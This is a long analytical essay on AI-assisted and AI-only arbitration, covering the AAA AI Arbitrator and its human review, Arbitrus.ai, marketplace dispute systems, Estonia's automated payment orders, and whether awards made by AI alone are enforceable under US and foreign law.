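The draft award contains brief reasoning and may cover damages, attorney's fees and costs. Under Rule R-8 the arbitrator can "approve, edit, or rewrite any part" of it, but the award is due within five business days of the feedback deadline. The association can extend this only in "unusual and exceptional circumstances". Within those five days the arbitrator may have to correct the issues, respond to the analyses, settle the amounts and review the draft.

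A week is probably enough for a contract, some photographs and a few emails, but it would not be enough for a delay claim with thousands of pages of site records. The American Arbitration Association considers the service unsuitable for complex cases, large claims and cases that need witnesses.

The fee also limits the review. The association does not publish how it splits the fixed $2,500 fee with the arbitrator, but even the whole sum would pay for only five hours from an arbitrator charging $500 an hour. If the arbitrator's share is also fixed, it gives the arbitrator a reason to review quickly. The American Arbitration Association has also told its arbitrators that greater speed and volume could bring them more work. The duty of diligence, the arbitrator's reputation and the association's special training in reviewing AI analyses encourage a more careful review. The rules do not expressly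 require the arbitrator to open the exhibits, though the duty of diligence may well imply that requirement.

Once the arbitrator has signed, the parties have ten business days to request corrections of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. The arbitrator cannot reconsider the decision itself.

### A "preliminary decision"

Parties who choose the service consent under Rule R-2(c) to "have the AI Arbitrator make a preliminary decision in the case". On the main page, the association assures users that the tool "does not make case decisions on its own" and that only the human arbitrator decides the case.

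The two statements can both be true because a preliminary decision binds nobody and the program cannot issue an award. But the main page also describes the AI as "mainly as an analytical and summarizing tool", which is a poor description of software that proposes who should win and how much they should get.

The association has been more direct elsewhere, in descriptions closer to Rule R-2(c) than its main page is. Its technology chief, Diana Didia, spoke in February 2026 to UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law. Her slides, the American Arbitration Association's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), describe AI that "performs structured legal reasoning, drafts decisions", with a human who reviews them, edits them if necessary and issues the award. A promotional page from the American Arbitration Association offers "Binding AI Arbitration" with "human-validated" awards.

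In November, Rule R-2(c) described the human arbitrator's role as "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" the preliminary decision. The February version added "revising as needed" after "reviewing". This gave the arbitrator no new power, because Rule R-8 already allowed a complete rewrite, but it made revision part of what the parties expressly agree to. The parties have agreed to let a program write the preliminary decision, but it is much less clear that they have agreed to an arbitrator who signs without reading the file. Whether a court would enforce such an award is a separate question.

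### The stages by category

The association's label for the service, "human-in-the-loop", is correct for the award, but not for everything that happens before it.

| Stage | What the program does | What people do | If they do nothing | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing and consent | Sets the timetable after both sides agree | Each party chooses whether to take part | No AI-led case | Human decision |
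| Summaries | Writes them | The parties confirm, edit or comment | The case moves on at the deadline | Human-on-the-loop, with the parties supervising |
| Choice of arbitrator | Selects a person from the roster | A party can object; the association can disqualify | The selection stands | Human-on-the-loop |
| Issue summaries and analyses | Writes them | The arbitrator edits them and must give feedback | The case does not reach the amounts | Human-in-the-loop |
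| Draft award | Proposes the outcome and writes the reasons | The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite it | It remains a draft | AI drafting, with no legal effect yet |
| Final award | Notifies the parties | The arbitrator signs | No award | Human-in-the-loop |
| Corrections | Passes on the request | The arbitrator rules on it | The award stands | Human decision |

The fully automated steps are clerical, such as confirming receipt of a submission or calculating a due date. The choice of arbitrator is the most consequential step that takes effect without human approval. Under the stricter definition of human-in-the-loop, whether the system qualifies depends mainly on what the arbitrator does in the Award Builder.

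### Advisory awards and simulated decisions

The parties can agree at the start to a non-binding award under Rule R-13. The process is the same and a human still signs, but the award is only advice. Neither side may use it as evidence in another proceeding, and no court may enter it as a judgment unless the parties agree otherwise. Until the July release, the platform selected a binding award by default, but users now have to choose. The platform does not offer binding arbitration in California. It accepts only claims for money, so an owner could not use it to seek an order to relay the floor.

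A separate product, the Resolution Simulator, involves neither a human arbitrator nor an opposing party. One party uploads its submissions and receives a simulated decision. The American Arbitration Association (2026) said in March that the simulator uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator. The law firm Dechert reported in April that the simulator would open in June for commercial and construction disputes, and by 9 July the platform offered users a choice between arbitration and simulation. In its June article *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, the association warned against confusing the two. The simulator is for planning and settlement, and its output is not binding.

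The simulator lets a party test its arguments before filing. The contractor could try several versions of its argument about notice and file the one that did best. The owner could do the same, and a simulation based on one side's papers will miss whatever the other side adds. The less often human arbitrators rewrite the AI's drafts, the better a simulated win predicts the award.

### Training and governance

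The program learned from more than 1,500 construction awards, and experts helped refine it, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025). The consulting firm McKinsey, whose AI unit QuantumBlack worked on the system, describes studying how arbitrators assess evidence and break down claims, and turning that knowledge into prompts and agents. The American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* adds that the models work from defined collections of material and use retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up relevant texts before writing. "Trained" therefore seems to cover several kinds of preparation. The arbitrators who took part were in the loop only in the machine-learning sense, meaning that they helped develop the system.

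An AI Governance Committee at the association oversees compliance, ethics and the models' outputs. Didia's slides outline the checks: tests on completed cases before launch, continuing review through human arbitrators' edits, and the ability to slow or pause expansion. The benchmark is "human parity", meaning that the program should do as well as a human arbitrator, but the slides give no score. The standard is sensible but needs a definition, because two competent arbitrators could disagree about whether the site manager's reply waived the notice requirement, and a draft that matched either of them might count as a success.

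Arbitrators' edits are also an ambiguous measure, because careful and careless reviewers can both leave drafts unchanged. To tell the two kinds of reviewer apart, the association could have a second arbitrator decide some of the same files without seeing the draft.

The governance work matters more now that the service covers a wider range of disputes. On 17 July 2026 the association described the AI Arbitrator as available only for construction cases. By 3 December its main page also offered it for two-party, documents-only commercial cases. Commercial disputes can involve anything from unpaid software fees to the sale of a business. The figure of 1,500 awards covers construction only, and the main page gives no figure for commercial awards.

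### Claimed savings and missing figures

The association claims cost savings of 35–45% and a resolution 20–25% faster. Quinn Emanuel understands the comparison to be with the association's traditional documents-only arbitration. If the savings refer only to the $2,500 fee, the traditional fee would be roughly $3,850 to $4,550, and the claim would leave out what the parties spend on lawyers, which is often the larger expense.

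The American Arbitration Association was publishing matching percentages before the AI Arbitrator had decided any case. On 13 October 2025, three weeks before the launch, it attributed savings of "35% or greater" and the same 20–25% gain in speed to "early testing", and there was still no award by March 2026. The main page now attributes matching figures to "early results from the AI Arbitrator". Later cases may have confirmed the original numbers, but the association has published no data that would show this.

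The association also has not published the number of cases the service has decided. The July release notes list fixes to the display of final awards and to the party names in them, so awards existed on the platform by then, possibly only in testing.

The association also has not published the override rate. It should be able to calculate the rate, because it holds the drafts and the signed awards and reviews arbitrators' edits for quality control. A useful figure would count changes to the outcome or amount separately from changes to the wording, since an arbitrator who edits only the wording has not overridden the draft's decision. For now, a party deciding whether to opt in cannot find out how often arbitrators change the result.

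## Which dispute systems decide without a human, or with one only on appeal?

The American Arbitration Association keeps a human arbitrator, but in February 2025 the American start-up Fortuna Arbitration launched Arbitrus.ai, software designed to run a case from the first filing to the award without one. In *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) predict that private AI arbitration will gradually take over much of public courts' work. Gandall and McLaren are founders of Fortuna, and the paper is partly a sales pitch.

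### Arbitrus.ai

Arbitrus both chooses the winner and writes the award. LawNext's *Legal tech startup to launch AI powered arbitration service promising reduced costs* (2025), by a legal journalist who had not seen the product in action, describes several stages. A group of models votes on the basic outcome, a large language model supplies the legal reasoning, and another program checks the response. If this is accurate, the program decides the result before it writes any reasons, so the reasons may not show why one side won.

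In version 1.1 of its rules, Fortuna Arbitration (2025) gives the respondent seven days to answer a claim and the claimant seven days to reply. Arbitrus may then order the parties to exchange documents and may hold a written hearing on the online portal. It rules within three days and issues the award within 30. Brian Potts, another founder, told LawNext that parties can submit video evidence, including cross-examination of witnesses. Arbitrus might therefore have to judge whether a witness is credible, which the American Arbitration Association's documents-only service does not have to do.

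Each award binds the parties, and the rules require "a human agent of Fortuna Arbitration" to sign it "on behalf of Arbitrus.ai". The agent does not have to read the file and has no express power to change the award. Fortuna may have staff review the program's work before the parties see it, but the rules require this only for certain rulings that could end a case early, such as a dismissal. LawNext reported that people would review the outputs at least during the initial phase, though Fortuna could stop this without amending its rules.

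Even Arbitrus is not clearly a fully automated system. Baum and Laux would probably call the signature a gate, which puts the signatory in the loop. Chiodo and colleagues would class the role of a signatory who can only sign or refuse as trivial monitoring. The second description fits better, because the signatory signs on the program's behalf and the rules do not make the decision the signatory's own.

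Parties can commit themselves to Arbitrus years before a dispute by putting Fortuna's model clause in a contract. The clause gives the assigned arbitrator sole authority to decide whether a dispute falls under the agreement and lets the other side give notice by email. By accepting the rules, the parties waive any argument that the use of AI is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the law professor Amy Schmitz raises the question of whether a court would enforce an award made this way.

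Fortuna may also sell predictions of Arbitrus's rulings. Either side can buy an estimate of its chances before anyone files a case, and the rules presume that both have done so. The rules forbid buying one after filing. These sales give the company a commercial interest in keeping Arbitrus predictable. Predictability could help parties settle, but that interest could also discourage the company from correcting a consistent mistake. Gandall and colleagues acknowledge that US law has not resolved whether telling a party in advance how the arbitrator would rule amounts to partiality.

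The paper advertises a cut in costs from $100,000 to a flat $10,000, but the fees in the rules vary with the size of the claim. For consumers with claims of up to $75,000, the filing and closing fees are $225 each. In the flooring dispute, the contractor's $80,000 claim would incur a $5,000 fee at filing and another $5,000 at the end, which the loser normally pays. The American Arbitration Association would charge $5,000 in total for the claim and the owner's counterclaim, including the cost of a human arbitrator.

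The company tested the program on 100 hypothetical cases. Gandall and colleagues report no hallucinations (invented cases or facts), no incomplete answers and two sources that did not support the point they were cited for. These checks are useful for assessing the quality of a written decision, but they do not measure how often the right side won.

Fortuna does not appear to have published a case count or the text of an award, and there is no public report of a court confirming or setting aside an Arbitrus award. There is therefore little evidence of whether the service works in practice as its rules prescribe.

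### Online marketplaces

Arbitrus needs a court's help if the loser refuses to pay, but a marketplace usually does not, because it controls the payment. Suppose a buyer reports that a parcel never arrived. The platform's software prompts the seller for a tracking number, compares the delivery record with the order and refunds the buyer if the seller has no proof. Staff might see the case only if the software cannot resolve it or the loser appeals.

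The best-known figures come from eBay. Colin Rule, who ran its online dispute resolution until 2011, has said that it handled about 60 million disputes a year and that software closed around 90% of them without staff. The figures are old, and they overstate how many disputes the software decided. In many of them, it collected details of the problem, suggested remedies and passed messages until the buyer and seller agreed, which is automated negotiation rather than adjudication.

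When the software does decide, it often applies a fixed rule. For example, the seller wins if the courier recorded a delivery. This keeps costs down and is usually right, but it gives the wrong result when the parcel went to the wrong door. To have someone look at a photograph of the door, the buyer must find the appeal button and explain the problem before the deadline.

A marketplace decision is not an arbitral award, and a buyer who loses can often take the seller to court or ask the card issuer to reverse the payment, though few will do so over a $30 parcel. Sellers have more at stake, since repeated losses can affect their standing on the platform. Marketplaces seldom publish how often users appeal or how often those appeals succeed, so outsiders cannot tell whether human review corrects many of the software's mistakes.

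### The Estonian "robot judge"

Courts have automated less than a widely repeated story suggests. In March 2019 *Wired* reported that Estonia's justice ministry had asked Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, to design a "robot judge" for small claims. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated the story and added that a human judge could revise the decisions. Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz* put the limit for claims at €7,000 and reported that parties could appeal to a human judge. These safeguards differ because a judge with a general power to revise decisions could act even if the losing party did not appeal.

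Three years later, in February 2022, the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the *Wired* article misleading in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) and denied that the public sector had ever had such a project "or even an ambition". The ministry is the best authority on its own projects, and later research supports its denial. Susi and Susi (2025), in *Digitalising Justice*, a study for the EU's fundamental rights agency, found that Estonia's justice system used AI mainly for back-office tasks and had no plans to use it for judicial decisions.

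Despite the denial, Estonia probably did have some ambition to automate court decisions. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Estonia* (2026), part of an Oxford survey of AI in justice systems, quotes a February 2020 remark by Villu Kõve, the chief justice, who would not rule out that AI could resolve some standard matters "from beginning to end", with people involved only in disputes or appeals. The ministry's statement also described a plan to automate the order for payment, a procedure whose department handled about half of all civil cases at the time.

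### What a payment order decides

A payment order lets a creditor collect an undisputed debt without a trial. Estonia's procedure, set out in Riigi Teataja's *Code of Civil Procedure*, covers fixed sums of up to €8,000, mostly owed under contracts. The creditor files electronically, affirms that the information is honest, and briefly describes the claim and the evidence for it, but does not submit the evidence.

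The court then sends the debtor a proposal to pay, which must explain that the court has not fully verified the claim. The debtor has 15 days to pay or object, or 30 if the proposal goes abroad. The debtor can object without giving reasons. The case then moves to ordinary proceedings, where the creditor must prove the claim, or ends if the creditor has asked for that. If the debtor does nothing, the court may issue an order that the creditor can enforce like a judgment.

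Accounts differ on who issues the order. In 2022 the ministry said court officials ran the procedure using a system that generated and sent all the documents, and that full automation was a future possibility. By March 2026 the Blavatnik School described a semi-automated process in which computer-generated orders go out automatically, while people handle matters such as jurisdiction and service (formal delivery of the papers to the debtor). IDEAL, a University of Naples website on cross-border debt enforcement, lists a judge, an assistant judge and the information system as possible issuers. These accounts are compatible if software issues routine orders and staff handle the rest, but they do not show how many orders go out without anyone looking at them.

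Even when software issues the order, it does very little of a judge's work. It checks whether the claim is of the right type and size, the form is complete, the debtor received the proposal and an objection arrived in time. Ordinary rule-based software can do this because each question has a definite answer and none requires weighing evidence. Of the seven steps in the flooring case, the software takes in the claim and issues the decision, but mostly skips the five in between.

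The contractor in that case could perhaps use such a procedure for an unpaid invoice of €8,000, and software could issue the order if the owner ignored the proposal. The procedure would have to stop if the owner objected that the floor had cracked, because someone would then have to decide the questions of notice and waiver. The Estonian software passes those questions to a court, whereas an AI that answered them would be doing the job that *Wired* described.

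Susi and Susi warn that digital tools could gradually displace human decisions, for instance by limiting the data a tool can handle. A payment-order form has some of this effect, because the court cannot notice a problem in documents it never receives.

### China, Latvia and Bulgaria

In China's internet courts, which handle disputes over online sales, loans and copyright, AI systems generate judgments under human oversight, according to *Robot judge* by Kendla, a lawyer at the Estonian firm Ellex. China's Supreme People's Court laid down in December 2022 that AI may assist judges but may not decide cases in their place. On this evidence, China has automated drafting, and its system belongs with the AI-drafted, human-signed decisions. Although a judge has to issue the Chinese judgment, its draft may involve far more AI reasoning than an Estonian payment order.

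Latvia has planned to automate decisions as well as drafting, but only for undisputed debts. *Urgent* (Rieksta-Liepiņa, 2025), an email from the Latvian justice ministry to its Estonian counterpart, describes payment orders that a system would generate from simplified applications and basic data checks. The orders "would not be made by a judge or any other person". The ministry asked whether Estonia had ever generated an erroneous order and whether the usual appeal procedure applied. This matters in practice because someone must have the authority to correct even a typing error.

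Bulgaria introduced a system in July 2025 that distributes payment-order applications among courts and automatically checks the data and documents. Information Services, the company that built it, advertises "complete automation of the procedure" in *Digital transformation in Justice*. The company does not make clear whether a judge still issues the order, so the phrase may refer only to the handling of the file.

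### When an appeal amounts to supervision

A judge or arbitrator who hears appeals sees only the cases that losing parties bring, so the parties have to monitor the system. A right of appeal therefore makes a system human-on-the-loop only if losing parties can use it in practice. They must know about the decision and be able to recognise a mistake and afford the appeal. The person who hears the appeal must have the power to correct the mistake.

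| System | What the software decides | Does the result bind? | How a human comes in | Known volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrus.ai | Facts, law and outcome | Yes, by contract | An agent signs; a party can appeal on limited grounds | No published count |
| Online marketplace | Often whether a fixed refund rule applies | It moves the money, but other remedies may remain | A party appeals, or the software refers the case | About 60 million disputes a year in older eBay figures, including settlements |
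| Estonian payment order | Whether the form is in order and the debtor has objected | Yes, enforceable like a judgment | The debtor objects, without giving reasons; staff handle some steps | About half of civil cases in 2022, but far fewer since |

Arbitrus gives human reviewers little power to correct mistakes. A party can appeal on the grounds that the program broke the procedural rules, invented a case or fact, applied an irrelevant rule or relied on an unrelated source. A committee at Fortuna decides whether to hear the appeal, and either the committee or a human arbitrator then rules on it. They can correct an award or order a retrial, but they cannot themselves reverse the program's decision on the merits. The rules do not require a human to conduct the retrial, so the case may go back to the same program.

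An owner who lost the flooring case because Arbitrus missed the waiver issue would struggle to appeal. The rules allow appeals over hallucinations, but that ground expressly excludes complaints that the program gave a fact too little consideration. The owner could try to argue that the decision did not properly address the claims, but on that ground the reviewer would defer to the program unless it had abused its discretion. If the appeal succeeded, the most likely remedy would be a retrial.

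The owner might not see enough of the reasoning to find a mistake. Arbitrus does not have to give reasons unless the parties ask for them at the start or the arbitrator thinks them appropriate. If an award cites no precedents, a party cannot check whether the arbitrator relied on an invented one. The cost of an appeal is also unclear, because the rules refer to a set appeal fee but their fee table lists only filing and closing fees.

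Estonian debtors have a much stronger formal right. They can object before the order exists, without identifying an error, and the objection sends the dispute to a court that can examine everything. A creditor cannot serve the proposal on an individual by publishing a notice. The Blavatnik School points out that the official description does not expressly tell parties that the initial decision is semi-automated, but this matters less because an objection has the same effect whether or not the debtor knows about the software.

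Arbitrus is stricter than the Estonian system when the respondent never replies. It cannot make an award on that basis alone, and the claimant still has to supply evidence, whereas the Estonian system treats silence as enough for an order. That is reasonable if debtors stay silent because they owe the money, but some may not understand the letter or may fear the cost of a trial. The order itself adds only the court fee and €20 towards the creditor's costs.

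This weakness was serious in consumer credit. ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* reported that many of the claims came from lenders who had not followed responsible-lending principles, and judges concluded that the procedure was unsuitable for these cases. Borrowers could have stopped any of the claims by objecting, without giving a reason, so the courts' decision suggests that judges did not trust borrowers to object to the bad ones.

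Appeal rates would help show whether people use these rights, but none are available for Arbitrus, and the Estonian consumer credit figures do not include an objection rate. Even a low appeal rate could leave many errors uncorrected. If a program decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, and only 20 of the people it wronged appeal, the appeal rate is 2%. A provider could present this as evidence that users are satisfied, although 80 wrong decisions would stand even if a human corrected every mistake that was appealed.

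To find those 80, someone has to look at cases that nobody appealed. The Estonian judges did something similar when they examined consumer credit as a category and took it out of the fast procedure. According to the yearbook of the Estonian courts (2026), payment-order matters fell by 34.3% in 2025. Other civil cases rose by 7% to 37,538, and Riigikohus (2026), the country's Supreme Court, attributes a considerable part of the rise to the removal of consumer credit from the fast procedure. The judges had more work as a result, but borrowers no longer had to object before a court would look at the loan.

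## Can an award made by AI alone be enforced?

An Estonian payment order binds the debtor because a statute gives it the force of a judgment. No such statute covers a decision made by a private company's software, so the winner has to persuade a court that the decision is an arbitral award. No court seems to have ruled on whether an AI working alone can make one.

Suppose the two sides in the flooring dispute agreed to let a program decide it without a human arbitrator. The program awards the contractor $80,000, and the owner refuses to pay. In the United States, the contractor would normally rely on the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 (FAA), which covers arbitration clauses in most commercial contracts. Under section 9, a court must confirm an award unless there are grounds to vacate, modify or correct it.

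### The argument from the statute's text

Letters Blogatory's *The Robot Arbitrator Can’t Issue Confirmable Awards*, a blog post by a lawyer who opposes AI arbitrators, argues that the court would have to refuse to confirm the contractor's award. The author wanted a dull, technical argument that would persuade even a judge who thinks machines can reason, and that only Congress could overcome.

The US Supreme Court wrote in *Loper Bright* (2024) that a statute has a single best meaning, fixed when the legislature enacted it. To find that meaning, the Court looks at dictionaries from the period and at the rest of the statute.

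The author first has to show that an award needs an arbitrator, because the body of section 9 mentions only an award "made pursuant to the arbitration". But the section's title is "Award of arbitrators", and judges may use a title to resolve doubt about the text's meaning. Section 5 provides for a single arbitrator unless the parties agree otherwise, and section 11 lets a court modify an award if the arbitrators ruled on something the parties never submitted to them.

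Another question is who can be an arbitrator. *Black's Law Dictionary* of 1910 defined an arbitrator as a "private, disinterested person" whom the parties choose to hear their dispute and give judgment, and *Webster's* of 1913 also defined one as a person. Section 7 of the Act lets arbitrators summon a witness to appear before them and requires them to sign the summons. It is hard to see how a program could do this.

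The author relies most on section 10, which lists the grounds for vacating an award. These include human failings: corruption or evident partiality in the arbitrators, misconduct such as refusing to hear relevant evidence, and other misbehaviour that prejudices a party. The author doesn't think it makes sense to call a program partial or corrupt, even if it has a statistical bias, and infers that Congress meant arbitrators to be human.

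In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), the parties had agreed that a court could overturn their award for legal error. Legal error is not among the grounds in the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA), and the Supreme Court refused to let the parties add it. If "arbitrator" in the FAA means a human, parties cannot change that by contract either. They can still use a program and comply with its decision, but neither can ask a court to enforce it under the FAA.

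*The Silicon Arbiter* (Evans, 2026), a two-part law journal article, also concludes that courts cannot enforce such awards under the Act as it stands. Evans and the blog's author began by writing together but separated over method and other issues, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than if they had never worked together.

The blog's author, however, thinks it is "probably (though not certainly)" consistent with the Act for AI to recommend an award that a human arbitrator then issues, and sees some merit in this for documents-only construction cases. On that view, the warehouse owner could defeat an $80,000 award that a program made alone, but probably could not defeat an identical award, with the same mistake, that a human arbitrator issued.

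### The argument from party autonomy

*Don't Kill the Baby! The Case for AI in Arbitration* (Broyde and Mei, 2024) begins its argument with the parties' agreement to arbitrate. Section 2 of the Federal Arbitration Act makes such an agreement "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable". Sections 3 and 4 require courts to pause a lawsuit and send the parties to arbitration on the terms they agreed. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court relied on this policy of enforcing arbitration agreements on their terms to uphold a clause that ruled out class proceedings.

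The Act does not define "arbitrator", and courts have accepted a wide range of procedures. Parties can agree to skip a live hearing or to use "baseball" arbitration, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's final offer. Broyde and Mei see the choice of a program to arbitrate as the same kind of agreement. They quote Judge Richard Posner, who wrote in 1994 that parties can stipulate whatever procedures they want, short of trial by battle or ordeal "or, more doubtfully, by a panel of three monkeys".

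They also draw the opposite conclusion from section 10. They argue that an AI arbitrator cannot commit misconduct such as unjustifiably refusing to postpone a hearing, and that using one therefore keeps the process within the Act's standards of fairness.

Amy Schmitz, the law professor who has doubts about Arbitrus, told Bloomberg Government that the drafters of the 1925 Act were certainly not thinking about robot arbitrators, but that it basically tells courts to enforce agreements and awards according to their terms. She still considers enforcement questionable if no human signs off on the award.

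### Testing the two arguments

Both sides make too much of section 10. If the program cuts off the last 40 pages of a long exhibit because the file exceeds its limit, and the manager's reply is on one of them, the owner loses the chance to have that evidence considered, even though nobody has misbehaved. A court could reasonably treat this as a refusal to hear the evidence, so Broyde and Mei are too quick to rule out misconduct by an AI. The example also counts against the blog post, because at least one of the supposedly human failings has a close equivalent in software. Another ground, that the arbitrators exceeded their powers, easily applies to a program.

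The ground of partiality is harder to apply to an AI arbitrator. If a provider tuned its program to favour the companies that send it the most cases, a party who lost to one of them would have an obvious grievance. But the Act refers to partiality "in the arbitrators", and a court might find none in the program and decide that the provider was not the arbitrator. This is a better reason for caution than the linguistic one, because a judge who confirmed the award would be applying a statute whose main protection against a crooked decision-maker might not work.

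The old dictionary definitions are weaker evidence than they seem, because every arbitrator in 1910 was a person and a definition from that year would mention a person whether or not this was essential. Courts also apply the Act's wording to newer technology. The Act requires a "written provision" for arbitration, and courts accept clauses that people agreed to by clicking a button on a website. In law, "person" often includes companies, so the definitions alone do not exclude a firm that decides cases by running software. They are stronger evidence against treating the software itself as the arbitrator, because it has no legal personality.

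The larger gap in the autonomy argument is that, in all the decisions Broyde and Mei rely on, the courts assumed that there was an arbitration. The decisions concern what an arbitration may cover and how it may proceed. Posner's remark, for example, came in a dispute over whether human arbitrators could award punitive damages. Two companies could validly agree to settle a dispute by tossing a coin, but few lawyers would call the result an award. Consent shows that the parties made a contract, but whether it is a contract for arbitration depends on the statute.

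*Hall Street* doesn't settle that question by itself. The parties in that case wanted to add to the Act's list of grounds for vacating awards. The Act has no comparable list of who may serve as an arbitrator, so a court would have to accept the natural-person reading before *Hall Street* became relevant. The blog's author is also uneasy about predicting the result, because courts sometimes give party autonomy too much weight in order to promote arbitration.

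The textual argument is the stronger of the two before a Supreme Court committed to original meaning, though it is far from certain to win. If it did, sections 3 and 4 would presumably not apply to an AI-only clause, and a party that had signed one years earlier could ignore it and sue, long before any award. A judge might instead appoint a human under section 5, which lets courts fill a vacancy. Courts faced a similar choice after the National Arbitration Forum, an American provider, stopped taking consumer cases in 2009, and many asked whether the named forum was integral to the bargain. An AI program may well have been integral for parties who picked it because it was cheap and fast.

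### State law

The blog post leaves open whether the contractor would do any better under state arbitration statutes, and under many of them it would probably do worse. The Revised Uniform Arbitration Act of 2000, which more than 20 states have adopted, defines an arbitrator as "an individual" and uses the broader word "person" to include companies. This wording points more clearly to a human arbitrator than anything in the federal Act.

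California's governor signed a law on 30 September 2026 that bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI (GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026). It will probably take effect on 1 January 2027. The law may not cover an award made by AI alone, because its wording assumes an arbitrator who delegates, and there is no such person when the parties appoint only a program.

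Federal law may also override state restrictions. In *Perry v. Thomas* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the FAA displaced a California statute that invalidated arbitration clauses in wage disputes, and Broyde and Mei expect the same protection for clauses that call for AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, found no conflict because the bill only guided the use of AI and did not affect which claims could go to arbitration. This argument is reasonable when a human arbitrator uses ChatGPT but weak when the contract names a program as the decision-maker, because the state would then be overriding a term of the agreement.

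David Horton, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that a categorical state ban on AI-only arbitration risks preemption unless the Supreme Court rules that automation is prohibited. If the Federal Arbitration Act covers only human arbitrators, it doesn't protect AI-only clauses and states can ban them, but if it also covers programs, a state ban could be preempted.

### Enforcing the result as a contract

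A party may still be able to enforce an award that a court cannot confirm. The Supreme Court noted in *Hall Street* that parties may go to court under state statutes or the common law as well as under the FAA. The contractor could sue the owner for breaking a promise to pay whatever sum the program set.

Courts routinely enforce similar promises. The buyer and seller of a company often let an accountant fix the final price, and insurers and policyholders let appraisers value a loss. English lawyers call this expert determination, and a party usually cannot escape the result just because the expert made a mistake. Contract law also does not require a human to produce the number. Landlords tie rents to a published price index, and traders settle contracts at prices that a computer calculates.

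However, the contractor would lose the shortcut of applying to confirm an award, which the owner can oppose on only a few narrow grounds. In a contract suit, the owner could demand documents about how the program works and raise any ordinary contract defence, such as that the clause was unconscionable or the program didn't do what the contract described. A consumer who had accepted the clause in a standard form would be more likely to succeed with these defences than the warehouse owner. Some American courts also distinguish appraisers, who put a value on a loss, from arbitrators, who decide liability. Estimating the cost of repairing the cracks is naturally a job for an appraiser, but deciding whether the contractor waived notice is not.

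Timing could also matter. Before 1925, American courts generally let either side withdraw from an arbitration until the arbitrator made an award, but enforced the award after that. If a court fell back on those rules, the owner could withdraw before the program decided, at the risk of a claim for damages, but not afterward.

Some parties may try to avoid courts. Lehmann, in *The New York Convention’s Borderline. Blockchain Arbitration and Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledges that some people may consider the whole debate moot because new technology allows "self-enforcement", for instance through a smart contract. This is a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it when a set condition is met. If the owner had paid $80,000 into one at the start, the contractor would get the money as soon as the decision came out, and the owner would have to sue to get it back. But a warehouse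 owner, unlike a marketplace buyer, has little reason to lock up the full price of a floor for the length of the job. The owner's suit would also raise the same questions about whether the decision was binding.

### Countries that require a natural person

Some national laws settle the question that the FAA leaves open. In legal language, a natural person is a human being, rather than a company or other body that the law treats as a person.

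| Law | Who may be an arbitrator | An award by AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| France, Article 1450 of the Code of Civil Procedure | A natural person with the full exercise of their rights | Not valid in a domestic case |
| Netherlands, Article 1023 of the Code of Civil Procedure | A natural person with legal capacity | A court could set it aside or treat it as non-existent |
| Spain, Article 13 of the Arbitration Act | A natural person with full civil rights | Probably the same as in the Netherlands |
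| Indonesia, Article 12 of the Arbitration Law | Among other conditions, someone at least 35 years old with 15 years' experience in the field | No program could realistically qualify |
| England, Arbitration Act 1996 | No express rule, but the arbitrator's authority is personal and ends on death | Uncertain |
| United States, FAA | No definition | Uncertain, but probably not confirmable |

Article 1450 also provides that if the parties name a company as arbitrator, the company may only organise the arbitration. If a French contractor and a French warehouse owner named an AI provider as arbitrator in their contract, the provider could therefore only organise the arbitration, and a human would still have to decide the case.

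The French rule has a limit that is easy to miss. Article 1506 lists the domestic provisions that carry over to international arbitration, and Article 1450 is not among them. A German and a Brazilian company with a seat in Paris therefore face no express ban on a non-human arbitrator. They would still have to reckon with the attitude of the French courts. A working group of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, found in April 2025 that adjudication must remain human-led, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Can AI-Assisted Arbitral Awards Survive Enforcement Under the New York Convention?*

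Walters, in *Robots replacing human arbitrators*, compared the laws of 11 jurisdictions, including Singapore, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found that none clearly provides for a robot arbitrator. This does not mean that they all prohibit one. Arbitration statutes seldom provide clearly for engineers either, and engineers serve as arbitrators because the parties choose them. Where the law does not address the question, a lawyer would have to argue from related provisions, as the blog post does with the FAA. In England, a lawyer could cite the provisions of the English Act that end an arbitrator's authority on death and let a court remove an arbitrator who is physically or mentally incapable.

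A few countries allow companies to serve as arbitrators. In *Debate*, a July 2026 exchange between three specialists on Kluwer Arbitration Blog, law professor Pietro Ortolani thinks this makes it hard to argue that arbitration everywhere requires a natural person. He adds that such appointments are very rare and may not extend to an AI system, which has no legal personality. An AI provider in one of these countries could perhaps accept the appointment and have its software decide, but it would then have to defend delegating the decision.

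### Awards that cross a border

The New York Convention, the treaty on enforcing foreign awards, does not define an award or require a human arbitrator. Article I covers awards by arbitrators whom the parties appoint for a particular case and awards by "permanent arbitral bodies", and an AI provider might argue that it is such a body. Federico Ast, the founder of Kleros, a dispute resolution platform that combines blockchain and AI, reads the text as requiring only a binding decision from a competent tribunal under a valid agreement. He has a commercial interest in this reading. Eidenmueller and Varesis (2020), in *What is an Arbitration?*, had already argued that arbitration run entirely by AI would become technically feasible and that the law should accommodate it.

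Sophie Nappert, an arbitrator and the third participant, thinks the treaty may still presuppose a human element. She argues that people want to be ruled thoughtfully, and that legal reasoning requires someone who knows something, whereas an AI may not know anything. A judge who agreed would still need a provision to support this view, most likely Article V, which lists the grounds for refusing enforcement.

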